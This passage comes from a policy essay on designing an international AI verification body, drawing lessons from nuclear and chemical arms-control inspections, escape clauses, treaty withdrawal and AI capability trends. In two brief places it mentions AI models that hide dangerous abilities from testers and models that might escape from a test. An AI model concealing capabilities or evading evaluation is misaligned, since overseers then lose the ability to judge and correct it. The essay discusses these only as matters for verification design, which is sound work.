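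An AI body may do best to match the vote to how much a visit could reveal. The test-ban treaty already does this in part. An approved inspection continues after its first progress report unless a majority of the council stops it, but drilling for radioactive samples needs a majority in favor. Under the sample agreement, counting chips, preserving records and each member's one unexplained visit a year could all begin without a vote. Re-running work that involves a company's weights at a site under suspicion could require a majority of the eligible council members. In the American-Chinese case, that would be 25 of 49, five fewer than under the test-ban rule. The evidence would already be safe from deletion by then.

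### Finding people who can judge the work

The test-ban treaty forbids inspectors and other staff to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. The director serves a four-year term, renewable once. These rules are sensible to copy. The treaty also allows only citizens of member states to be inspectors or professional staff, which is riskier for AI. If the United States stayed out, a body with this rule could not hire Americans for these jobs, and many of the people with experience training frontier models are American.

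Pay is the more obvious obstacle. Leading AI companies offer experienced researchers more than a million dollars a year, several times what a senior UN official earns. The total cost would be bearable for a small inspectorate. Sixty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $30 million a year, compared with perhaps $11 million at ordinary UN salaries. But member states would have to exempt the body from the UN's common pay scales, and other agencies would object.

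Public bodies can hire some capable people for less than AI companies pay. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind at far lower salaries. Access to unreleased models and a belief in the work evidently help attract them. But the institute recruits for one friendly government, and an international inspectorate would need similar people from several countries, including China.

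Ordinary engineers can count chips, install meters and compare digital fingerprints, but experts are needed to decide whether a safety test was serious or whether a mismatched record is an innocent error. Expertise goes out of date, so the OPCW's practice of limiting most professional staff to about seven years of service may suit AI better than a lifetime career. However, inspectors on limited terms will be thinking about their next employer, which could be a company they inspect. Using AI models to read training code would relieve the shortage of experts, but the best models come from those same companies, so inspectors would need to compare answers from several developers' models.

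Governments could also lend staff to the body and keep paying them, which is called secondment. This is quick and cheap, but a seconded official's next promotion depends on their home government. A reasonable compromise would let seconded staff build tools and train regulators, while only the body's own employees inspect sites and write findings.

#### When the host can reject inspectors

States usually have some say over which inspectors may enter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can object at any time to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the member is notified of an inspection, it can't have any accepted inspector removed from the inspection team. Nuclear safeguards agreements also let states refuse individual inspectors or withdraw acceptance of them.

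In September 2023, Iran used its right to refuse inspectors to bar several of the IAEA's most experienced ones. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of the core group working in the country. Iran broke no explicit limit on refusals, but the agency lost people who knew Iran's enrichment plants well. The pool of AI experts is so small that a host could exclude most of the specialists in a particular technique by objecting to a dozen people. A treaty could give each state a fixed number of refusals, perhaps 10% of the list, and require it to accept everyone else.

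### Private auditors

A body that can't hire enough experts could use outside ones. The OPCW, for example, sends samples to designated laboratories for chemical analysis. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that these laboratories must take part in proficiency tests to keep their status. An AI body could similarly test auditors by giving them models whose makers had deliberately hidden a dangerous ability, and drop auditors that repeatedly failed to find it.

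Even a skilled auditor has a reason to report good news if its client can replace it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a field experiment on this incentive in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the plants they inspected then reduced their pollution.

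The result is encouraging for the sample agreement's rule on testing before release, because the reforms changed how firms were hired without needing better experts. Companies could pay into a fund, and the body could assign a qualified tester to each model. Rechecking a model is harder than rechecking a chimney in Gujarat, where someone could repeat the same measurement. Two competent teams can reach different conclusions about a model, so a disagreement would not prove that the first team was lying. There are also few AI testing firms, and many of their employees may hope to work for a developer later. Auditors can supply evidence under these conditions, but the body's staff and members should still decide whom to inspect and what counts as a violation.

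### Whoever pays can stop the work

A government that loses a vote can still withhold its dues. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. In recent years, the OPCW has had roughly €80–90 million a year and the CTBTO about $130 million. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, so each costs at most about €57,000, including laboratories and headquarters. Even if an AI inspection cost ten times as much, ten site visits and 26 re-runs would cost about €21 million a year.

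The amounts are small for the governments concerned, but the agencies are short of money. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, report that the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the IAEA's budget, increasingly pay late. They call this "bullying behaviour". In June, the EU's statement to the *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) relayed a warning that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid.

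States sometimes underpay agencies whose work they support. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had identified the two agencies affected as directly serving American security. American arrears also account for most of the OPCW's shortfall, which equals a quarter of its budget. The problem extends to the UN itself, where the same two countries account for 42% of the regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026).

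Members that do pay have also held budgets down. The IAEA's 2026 budget doesn't rise with inflation, and neither does the draft for 2027. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, counts the 2027 draft as another 3.8% cut. The agency fills some of the gap with voluntary contributions, but Carlson and Tilemann warn that these contributions can give donors too much influence over its priorities. A donor might, for example, pay generously for inspections of its rivals.

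The standard penalty for not paying dues is weak. A member of the IAEA or the CTBTO loses its vote only after falling two years behind, which is enough time for a state to complete several large training runs. The penalty is even weaker for a state that fears inspection, because it couldn't vote on an inspection of its own sites even if it had paid.

Reserves would help cover unpaid contributions. The EU (2026) supports raising the IAEA's working capital fund to one twelfth of its regular budget, about a month of spending. If the two countries that owe 45% of the budget paid nothing and everyone else paid steadily, the fund would last a little over two months. Covering the shortfall for a full year would take a reserve of 45% of the annual budget. An AI body could build one before inspections start, when its costs are low.

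The body could also charge companies a yearly fee for each chip. The 40 sites in the sample agreement hold 2 million chips, so a fee of €50 per chip would raise €100 million a year, more than the OPCW's budget. The fee would be tiny next to the price of a leading chip, which costs tens of thousands of dollars. Governments could still forbid their companies to pay, but they would have to do so openly, whereas a government's late payment can pass for a budget delay.

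### Using members' secrets

An AI body would depend on national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, but those agencies are often reluctant to share what they know for fear of exposing their sources. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, 2019) argues that states will share more with an international body that can use secret information without circulating it. It found that after the IAEA strengthened its protection of intelligence, members shared more intelligence with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

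The second finding is harder to credit to the reform than the first, because the IAEA made its changes in the 1990s, when the Cold War had ended, the discovery of Iraq's program had alarmed governments, and inspectors' other powers were growing. Carnegie and Carson also point out that states with good intelligence gain quiet influence, because they can expose their rivals' violations and say nothing about their friends'.

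So inspectors have to check the tips they receive. In early 2003, the IAEA showed that US-supplied documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. A more useful tip came in 2018, when Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. IAEA inspectors took samples there the next year and found particles of processed uranium. A tip about a secret data center should likewise be a reason to look at power records or request a visit, but never a finding by itself.

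#### Espionage through the inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs after the 1991 war, relied heavily on governments. They lent it most of its experts, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it. From 1996, some inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units that were moving evidence. American, British and Israeli specialists helped decode the recordings. This eavesdropping was arguably part of UNSCOM's job, since Iraq was obstructing the inspections.

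The operation then served other purposes. The Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported in January 1999 that the United States had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraq's security apparatus, including the units that protected Saddam Hussein. In March, the Post reported that American intelligence had also hidden listening equipment in the relay system for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, without telling the commission's leaders, and had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications.

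The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. Iraq had stopped cooperating months earlier, so the spying didn't cause that break. But it confirmed what Iraq had been saying about the inspectors and strengthened the position of Russia and other governments that wanted to replace the commission. The Security Council created a successor a year later, and inspections resumed only in November 2002. The successor's head, Hans Blix, put his inspectors on UN contracts and insisted that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors.

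The temptation to spy through inspection equipment would be greater with AI, because a network tap in a data center would have direct access to the traffic a rival wants to read, whereas a camera relay in Iraq was only a convenient place for an antenna. Blix's two rules would be a minimum. Before the devices go into service, the inspected state should also be able to examine a random sample down to the chip and keep a few. Finding even one spying device would give the host a good excuse to remove them all.

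### How chemical inspectors gained the power to name perpetrators

For its first two decades, the OPCW could report that chemical weapons had been used in Syria but not who had used them. In 2015, the UN Security Council created a temporary joint investigation with the OPCW to identify the attackers. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In 2017, they attributed a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun to the government. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed proposals to extend their mandate, and the investigation ended.

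Britain and its partners then turned to the OPCW's full membership, where no country has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, they proposed that the organization's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal needed two thirds of the votes cast and passed by 82 to 24, 11 more than necessary. Russia, Syria and Iran were among those opposed, and Russia maintained that only the Security Council could assign blame. That November, opponents tried to block funding for the new investigative team, but the budget passed by 99 to 27.

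In its first report, published in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria refused to let the team in, so the evidence came from witnesses, samples, medical records, satellite images and outside experts. Russia and Syria rejected the report.

The same power was lost in a forum where one state could veto it and survived in one where blocking it would have taken a third of the voters. The change also did damage, because an organization that had usually decided by consensus now voted regularly on its most divisive questions. Some of that damage may have been unavoidable once a member was using chemical weapons, whichever forum identified it as the user.

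An AI treaty should settle this question before anyone is under suspicion. It also has to separate who carried out a violation from whether the state is responsible, two judgments that tended to be combined in the Syrian cases because they involved the state's own air force. Staff could establish that a developer ran an undeclared training run at a particular site, and state how confident they were. The only evidence on whether the government ordered the run, tolerated it or failed to notice it may be intelligence from a rival government. Staff should report what they know about that too, but it would be better to let the other members decide whether the state has broken its promise, by a vote that excludes both the accuser and the accused.

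## Escape clauses, rule changes and withdrawal

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in software that runs hospitals across a member state. A developer there has finished a model that could find and repair the flaw within days. Under the sample agreement, the developer must wait for outside testers, who need three more weeks. The government wants to break the rule openly, just this once, and comply with it afterward.

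An escape clause would let a government suspend a duty for a time. If the rule itself is the problem, members could change it for everyone. A government with neither option has to obey, cheat or leave.

### Why an escape has to cost something

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modeled when an escape clause helps an agreement survive. Two governments promise each other low trade barriers, and the model then works as follows:

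1. Each government weighs consumers, who want cheap goods, against domestic firms, which want protection. The firms' political influence changes unpredictably. A government knows how strong the pressure at home is now, but not how strong it is abroad or how strong it will be later.
2. The stronger the pressure, the more a government gains by breaking its promise. Call this gain $B$.
3. Without an escape clause, a broken promise ends the agreement for good. Cooperation lasts only if governments value the future enough to resist the largest $B$ that could ever occur.
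4. With a clause, a government can pay a price $k$ to suspend its duty for one period. The other side tolerates this because it may need the clause itself one day.
5. Let $K$ be the price at which a government is indifferent between paying to stay in and quitting forever. If $k$ is no higher than $K$, the government keeps its promise while $B$ is below $k$ and otherwise suspends it. If $k$ is higher than $K$, the clause is useless, and the government quits once $B$ exceeds $K$.
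6. Before all this, the governments bargain over $k$. If they are identical, they choose the price that makes the agreement most valuable to both, up to a maximum of $K$.

A government will pay without being forced, because paying preserves its reputation. The institution only has to confirm the payment to the other members.

In the restraint-or-race game, as before, shared restraint is worth 3 points a year to each state, a shared race 1, racing alone 4 and restraining alone 0, and each year counts for 80% as much as the one before. This version adds a crisis, which has a 10% chance of hitting each state each year, independently of the other, and makes racing worth 11 extra points to that state that year. Breaking the promise then gains a state 1 point in an ordinary year and 12 in a crisis.

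Without an escape clause, a state in crisis breaks its promise. To keep it, the state would have to value next year at least 93% as much as this one. At least one of the two states has a crisis in 19% of years, so the agreement lasts about five years on average.

With a clause, the price has to exceed 1 point, or both states would suspend their duties even in ordinary years. The upper limit depends on how much the agreement is worth. Before any payments, it gives each state an average of 3.9 points a year, compared with 2.1 in a permanent race. Each state expects to pay $k$ in one year out of ten, and all later years together count for four times this one. A state in crisis therefore pays rather than quits if

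$$k \le 4\,(3.9-2.1-0.1k),$$

or up to about 5.1 points. At a price of 2, each state's gain over a permanent race is 56% larger than it would be without a clause, even though at least one of them suspends its duty in 19% of years. If the price goes to the other state as compensation instead of being lost, the upper limit rises to 7.2, because each state receives the payment as often as it makes it.

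### What trade agreements show

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that used the main escape clause had to show serious injury to an industry, then compensate the affected exporters or accept retaliation. Governments owed no compensation for antidumping duties, which they imposed on foreign firms they accused of selling at unfairly low prices. According to Rosendorff and Milner, governments used the escape clause about 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used antidumping duties more than 2,000 times in the three decades after 1970.

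Bown (2002) points out that rare use of an escape clause can look like good compliance when governments are using easier ways out of their commitments. In the 1990s, trade negotiators tried to fix this by making the escape clause easier to use. They removed exporters' right to retaliate during its first three years of use, and banned the "voluntary" export limits that importing countries had pressed on their suppliers. Antidumping still remained popular, with 333 new measures between 1995 and 1997.

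Schropp (2010) argues that every way of escaping a commitment in the world trade system compensates the injured side too little, so members break their promises too often and promise too little. An AI agreement could have the same problem. A government might call a model a military system, or decide that giving it to a favored customer isn't a "release". If governments can use excuses like these without penalty, no government will pay compensation to use the formal clause. A national security exception that each state interprets for itself would be the easiest way out, and the United States has long claimed the right to interpret the trade exception for itself.

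Escape clauses may also lead states to promise more. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this on the World Trade Organization (WTO). A state needs a domestic antidumping mechanism to use antidumping duties, so they compared states that had one with states that didn't. Their statistical model accounted for two selection effects. Joining the WTO makes a state more likely to set up such a mechanism, and governments that already plan to open their markets may set one up as a precaution. After this correction, states with a mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO, to accept tighter legal limits on their tariffs, and to charge lower tariffs in practice.

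This is good evidence for the model, with two reservations. Corrections of this kind rest on assumptions about causes that nobody has measured, as in the dispute over the IMF's Article VIII. Lower tariffs also don't necessarily mean freer trade. Kucik's later dissertation, *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions* (2010), describes critics who think flexible agreements merely replace tariffs with less visible barriers.

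Kucik's dissertation also covers who wants flexibility. In 330 trade agreements, the makeup of the domestic economy strongly predicted the agreement's design. Firms that compete with imports want escape clauses that are easy to use, while exporters want guaranteed access to foreign markets. Larger economies are better able to get the terms their firms prefer. In AI, the same company could want both easy suspension of the rules at home and rigid rules for its foreign rivals. The United States and China would have the most power to get such terms.

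### When a suspension gives a lasting lead

Arms control treaties rarely have escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner note that the main US–Soviet missile treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice, but not suspend its duties temporarily. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control, where the public is less organized and the military often helps negotiate the treaty. By this reasoning, an AI agreement needs escape clauses, because AI companies lobby hard and AI markets change quickly.

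Another explanation seems at least as plausible to me, and it supports the opposite conclusion. In the trade model, a suspension leaves no lasting advantage, because imports resume once the tariff ends. But a state that suspends limits on weapons or AI may keep what it built during the suspension.

In the earlier version of the game where a year's head start is worth 12 points, a state gains 9 points by breaking the promise even in an ordinary year. No penalty for suspension would work in this version. It would have to exceed 9 points to prevent abuse, but no state would give up more than 8 to save the agreement, since that is all it stands to lose if the agreement ends.

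A short time limit can help. If the value of a lead is proportional to its length, a state gains only 0.75 points from a one-month suspension, and a moderate price is again enough. But an escape clause must not cover anything a state could finish within the month. If a treaty capped training, for instance, a country with all 40 sites could complete a forbidden run in less than six days. The sample agreement has no cap, so its escape clause can be fairly safe if inspectors can always see what companies are training.

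### An escape clause for the sample agreement

| Duty | What a member may suspend | What it must still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declare data centers | Nothing | Declare every site |
| Declare large training runs | The 30-day wait | Declare the run before it starts |
| Test models before release | The rule that testing must finish first | Let the testers finish after release |
| Report serious incidents | Sharing details with other members | Report to the body's staff within 72 hours |

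Four conditions would apply to every suspension:

- **Notice.** The government tells the body which duty it is suspending, for which model and why, before the company acts. An unannounced suspension is a violation.
- **Time limit.** A suspension ends after 30 days. The council can extend it once, and no member can use more than 60 days in any two years.
- **Continued inspection.** Inspectors keep all their access, and the company preserves its records. They can then check that it used the suspension only for the stated purpose.
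- **Compensation.** The company offers the model to defenders in other member states on the same terms. It also gives back the time it gained, by delaying its next model above the compute threshold by one day for each day of testing it skipped.

In the hospital case, the developer releases its model three weeks early, and hospitals in other countries can use it too. In return, the developer holds back its next large model for an extra three weeks after it passes its tests. This delay roughly cancels the commercial lead from the early release. It would not be enough if the developer permanently kept the customers it won during those weeks, so the council should be able to add a fee.

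The clause should cover only models that the company runs on its own computers, because the company can switch those off if the testers later find a serious danger.

### Changing the rules for everyone

A badly set compute threshold could cause trouble for years. Ordinary treaty amendments are slow and usually bind only the states that ratify them. Treaties on ozone, shipping and chemical weapons have faster procedures for changing their technical rules.

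#### Ozone: a vote that binds everyone

Members of the *Montreal Protocol* can adjust the limits on chemicals that it already controls. They must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. They first try to reach consensus, and if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. The provision quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* makes the decision binding on all members, normally six months after they receive formal notice, so the whole process normally takes at least a year. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996), the main adjustments voted on in December 1995 took effect eight months later.

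The two-thirds majority originally also had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment program, replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all others. Neither version would work well for AI. If changes needed the support of members with half the compute, the United States alone could block them. If changes needed a majority of the states with leading developers, and the United States and China were the only such states, each would have a veto because a majority of two states requires both.

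Adjustments also can't add new chemicals. That requires an amendment, which binds only the members that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to an amendment controlling hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, but the United States didn't ratify it until 2022.

#### Shipping: silence counts as consent

SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, uses tacit acceptance. A technical amendment takes effect unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object by a deadline. The treaty's 1960 version required two thirds of the members to accept each amendment explicitly, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect.

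Under tacit acceptance, governments can't block a change by failing to respond, but the process isn't fast. It normally takes at least two years: six months to circulate the proposal, a year for objections and another six months before the rule applies. New security rules for ships and ports took effect in July 2004, almost three years after the September 11 attacks that prompted them.

A state that objects to a SOLAS amendment before the deadline is not bound by it. An AI agreement should not allow this opt-out for definitions or thresholds, which must be the same for every member.

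#### Chemical weapons: one objection and eight more months

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals that October. According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the organization's council recommended the change on January 14, 2019. It would have been approved automatically if no member had objected within 90 days, but one did, so the full membership had to decide.

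Russia initially opposed the proposal but changed its position once the others accepted its own proposal to list different chemicals, according to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Members adopted both proposals by consensus on November 27, 2019, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The new listings took effect on June 7, 2020, nearly 20 months after the first proposal. Without the objection, the process could have taken about 12 months.

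Inspectors had to wait even longer for the first declarations. The convention set no specific deadlines for declaring activities with newly listed chemicals, so OPCW staff derived them from existing rules. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave facilities already working with the chemicals until October 2, 2020, almost two years after the proposal.

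The delay did less damage than it might have, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The lists mainly determine what members must declare and what inspectors check. Drafters of an AI agreement should copy this structure. They could write a general ban on using AI to develop biological weapons into the main text, and put the thresholds and test methods that inspectors need in an annex that is easy to change.

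Technical staff could propose changes to the sample agreement's annex at any time. A change would take effect for all members after 60 days unless a third of them, or both the United States and China, objected. Neither country could block a change alone, and they might not accept that. To reassure legislatures that dislike approving future rules in advance, the treaty could require normal ratification for any new duty and for any change to the compute threshold by more than a factor of ten.

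### Leaving

States leave treaties more often than the few famous exits suggest. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Withdrawals were few compared with ratifications in that period, and some were routine, as when a state left an old labor convention because it had joined the replacement. Helfer argues that a right to leave, like an escape clause, can encourage states to join and to accept more demanding commitments. But it also lets members threaten to leave during later bargaining.

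*Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, studied 493 intergovernmental organizations and found about 200 withdrawals since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences diverged from those of other members, and when other members had left. Nationalism, the popular explanation, was not the main cause. The findings are discouraging for an AI agreement, because the United States and China already disagree about global governance, and if either left, the other would lose much of its reason to stay. Withdrawal may also be becoming more common. In January 2026 the US government announced it would leave 66 international organizations, including many UN bodies.

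#### North Korea and the missing 89 days

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations and asked to see two undeclared sites. It suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

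In December 2002, during a new dispute over uranium enrichment, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other members never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

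The notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty was supposed to give other states time to respond while the treaty still applied. North Korea avoided most of it, and inspectors had lost their access before it announced its withdrawal. An AI treaty should specify that a canceled notice does not shorten the notice period for a later withdrawal, that inspectors and their instruments stay until the last day, and that expelling them is a violation. A state should also remain answerable for violations it committed as a member, as the UN Security Council affirmed for the nuclear treaty in 2009.

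#### New START and the wrong kind of suspension

New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. The United States called Russia's February 2023 suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data and notifications in response.

Russia said it still kept the treaty's main promises, such as the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads, and had suspended only the verification. A good escape clause instead suspends a duty while inspections continue, because the other side can tolerate a temporary suspension only if it can see how far it goes. A formal escape clause might not have changed Russia's decision, which was tied to the war in Ukraine, but it would have given the United States an agreed standard for judging that decision.

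The treaty ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the two countries used in 2021. When it expired in February 2026, no successor was ready. The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially had a 25-year term, but its members voted in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. An AI agreement should likewise continue by default, with scheduled reviews. Otherwise, it could lapse simply because relations are bad at the deadline.

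### How fast AI changes while treaties wait

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow by a factor of $2^{t/3.6}$ in $t$ months.

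| Procedure | Time | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspension under the sample agreement | 30 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Withdrawal notice under the nuclear treaties | 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment, at the fastest | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Novichok listing | Almost 20 months | 5.5 | 45 times |
| Shipping safety amendment, at the normal minimum | 24 months | 6.7 | 102 times |

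The hundredfold figure is sensitive to the doubling time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, two-year growth would be only about 11 times. It also acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, varying the treatment of human completion times, and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10%, two-year growth would be between roughly 67 and 170 times.

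A model's capability and danger don't grow in proportion to its time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Success on test tasks may also overstate success at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Time horizons also don't directly measure whether a model can help build a biological weapon, hide its abilities or escape from a test.

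Even at the slower rate, a two-year procedure is too slow for any rule tied to what models can do. A test that is difficult when negotiators choose it could be trivial by the time members use it. The annex could therefore set a compute threshold and a formula for updating it. Every three months, staff would measure how much compute developers need to reach a fixed level of capability and lower the threshold in proportion, with a vote only if members objected. The duties to declare sites and preserve records go out of date more slowly because they don't depend on a capability score.

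A state could use three months' notice of withdrawal to carry out work it has already prepared, so the period is less safe than it looks from the improvement in the leaver's models, which would be less than one doubling. China could finish two threshold-size training runs in that time with all six of its sites, and the United States could finish eleven with its 30. If inspectors stay, other members would see these runs and have time to prepare a response. If the inspectors have already left, as in North Korea, the notice period only gives the leaver a head start. A full year of notice would give the others more time, but it would also bind a state for more than three doublings to an agreement it no longer trusts, and such a state might expel the inspectors and leave anyway.

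## From a suspicious finding to consequences

Inspectors usually find an anomaly, such as a power reading that doesn't fit the declared work, and rarely catch a violation outright. Because the anomaly may have an innocent cause, the body's staff ask the state for an explanation, visit the site and report what they found. Member states then decide whether the state broke its commitment and how to respond. The accused state can delay the process at any of these steps.

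| Step | How long it takes | How the accused state can stall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarification | 48 hours under the test-ban treaty, 10 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention; years in Iran's case | Answer in part, then change the story |
| Follow-up visit | About 5 days for a chemical challenge inspection; Iran kept inspectors out of two sites for about seven months in 2020 | Argue about boundaries, reject inspectors, clean the site |
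| Technical finding | Up to 30 days after a chemical challenge inspection; three years after the attacks on Ltamenah in Syria | Withhold records, dispute the samples, produce late documents |
| Political decision | A year after the Ltamenah report; 15 months from the finding on Iran to its referral | Offer cooperation just before the vote, persuade members to abstain |
| Response | 30 days for the return of UN sanctions on Iran; never, where an ally used its veto | Find an ally with a veto, threaten to leave |

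The written deadlines are fairly short. Most of the delay came from steps without a deadline, or from states that missed one and faced no penalty. An AI treaty should therefore set a deadline for every step and start the next step whenever a state misses a deadline.

### Iran: a finding, then no access

In the six years after IAEA inspectors found processed uranium at Turquzabad, Iran gave no explanation that the agency considered technically credible, and it cleaned up some of the places inspectors wanted to examine. The IAEA's board passed five resolutions urging Iran to cooperate. On June 12, 2025, it adopted a sixth, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which found Iran in breach of its obligations.

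The finding concerned Iran's failure to account for undeclared material and activities, mostly from a program that ended in the early 2000s. The board did not accuse Iran of building a bomb, but it found that the agency could not verify that Iran had kept all its nuclear material out of weapons. It said this raised questions for the UN Security Council, but put off deciding when to send the council a formal report.

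Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant, as DW reported. It declared a plant at Isfahan to the IAEA the same day, and inspectors planned to visit on June 13. That morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in. The vote is very unlikely to have caused the attack, which must have taken far longer than a day to prepare, but the timing made it easy for Iran to connect the two. Later that month, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, partly because the agency had not condemned the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

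Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since. After another board resolution in November 2025, Iran canceled an agreement on how they might return (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In June 2026 the board noted that Iran had done nothing to correct the breach in 12 months (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), but again only threatened a referral. It finally referred Iran to the Security Council on September 9, which was 454 days after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. The remaining board member couldn't vote because it was behind on its dues (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

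The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Inspectors have missed about 17 monthly checks on this uranium. They don't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, they inspected only the Bushehr power plant, which was undamaged (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

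Iran says monitoring can't resume while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities again. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspections. Iran may be using the threat as an excuse, but declaring a site does tell an enemy where to strike. AI data centers would face the same problem, so the body's members should promise not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan signed such a pledge for their nuclear facilities in 1988.

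#### The sanctions that a veto couldn't stop

UN sanctions on Iran returned on schedule under a "snapback" rule, which the Security Council adopted when it lifted them as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. Any party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member friendly to Iran therefore could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning, while any Western permanent member could veto a resolution to continue the relief.

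Britain, France and Germany made the complaint in August 2025. A last attempt to extend the sanctions relief failed, with 4 votes in favor and 9 against (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned on September 28.

Carrying out the UN sanctions on Iran has been harder. The panel of experts that would monitor them had a fixed term, unlike the committee it served, so the Security Council had to renew it (The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed the renewal, although 11 of the 15 members supported it. The two countries maintain that the Council no longer has authority over the issue. The committee itself had no chair, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026).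 Drafters who copy the snapback rule should therefore also make sure that no later vote can remove the people who monitor the penalty.

### Syria: most of the stockpile, then more attacks

Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons material in 2013, and international inspectors saw almost all of it leave the country within a year. Syrian forces could not use the chemicals that had been removed, whatever happened later.

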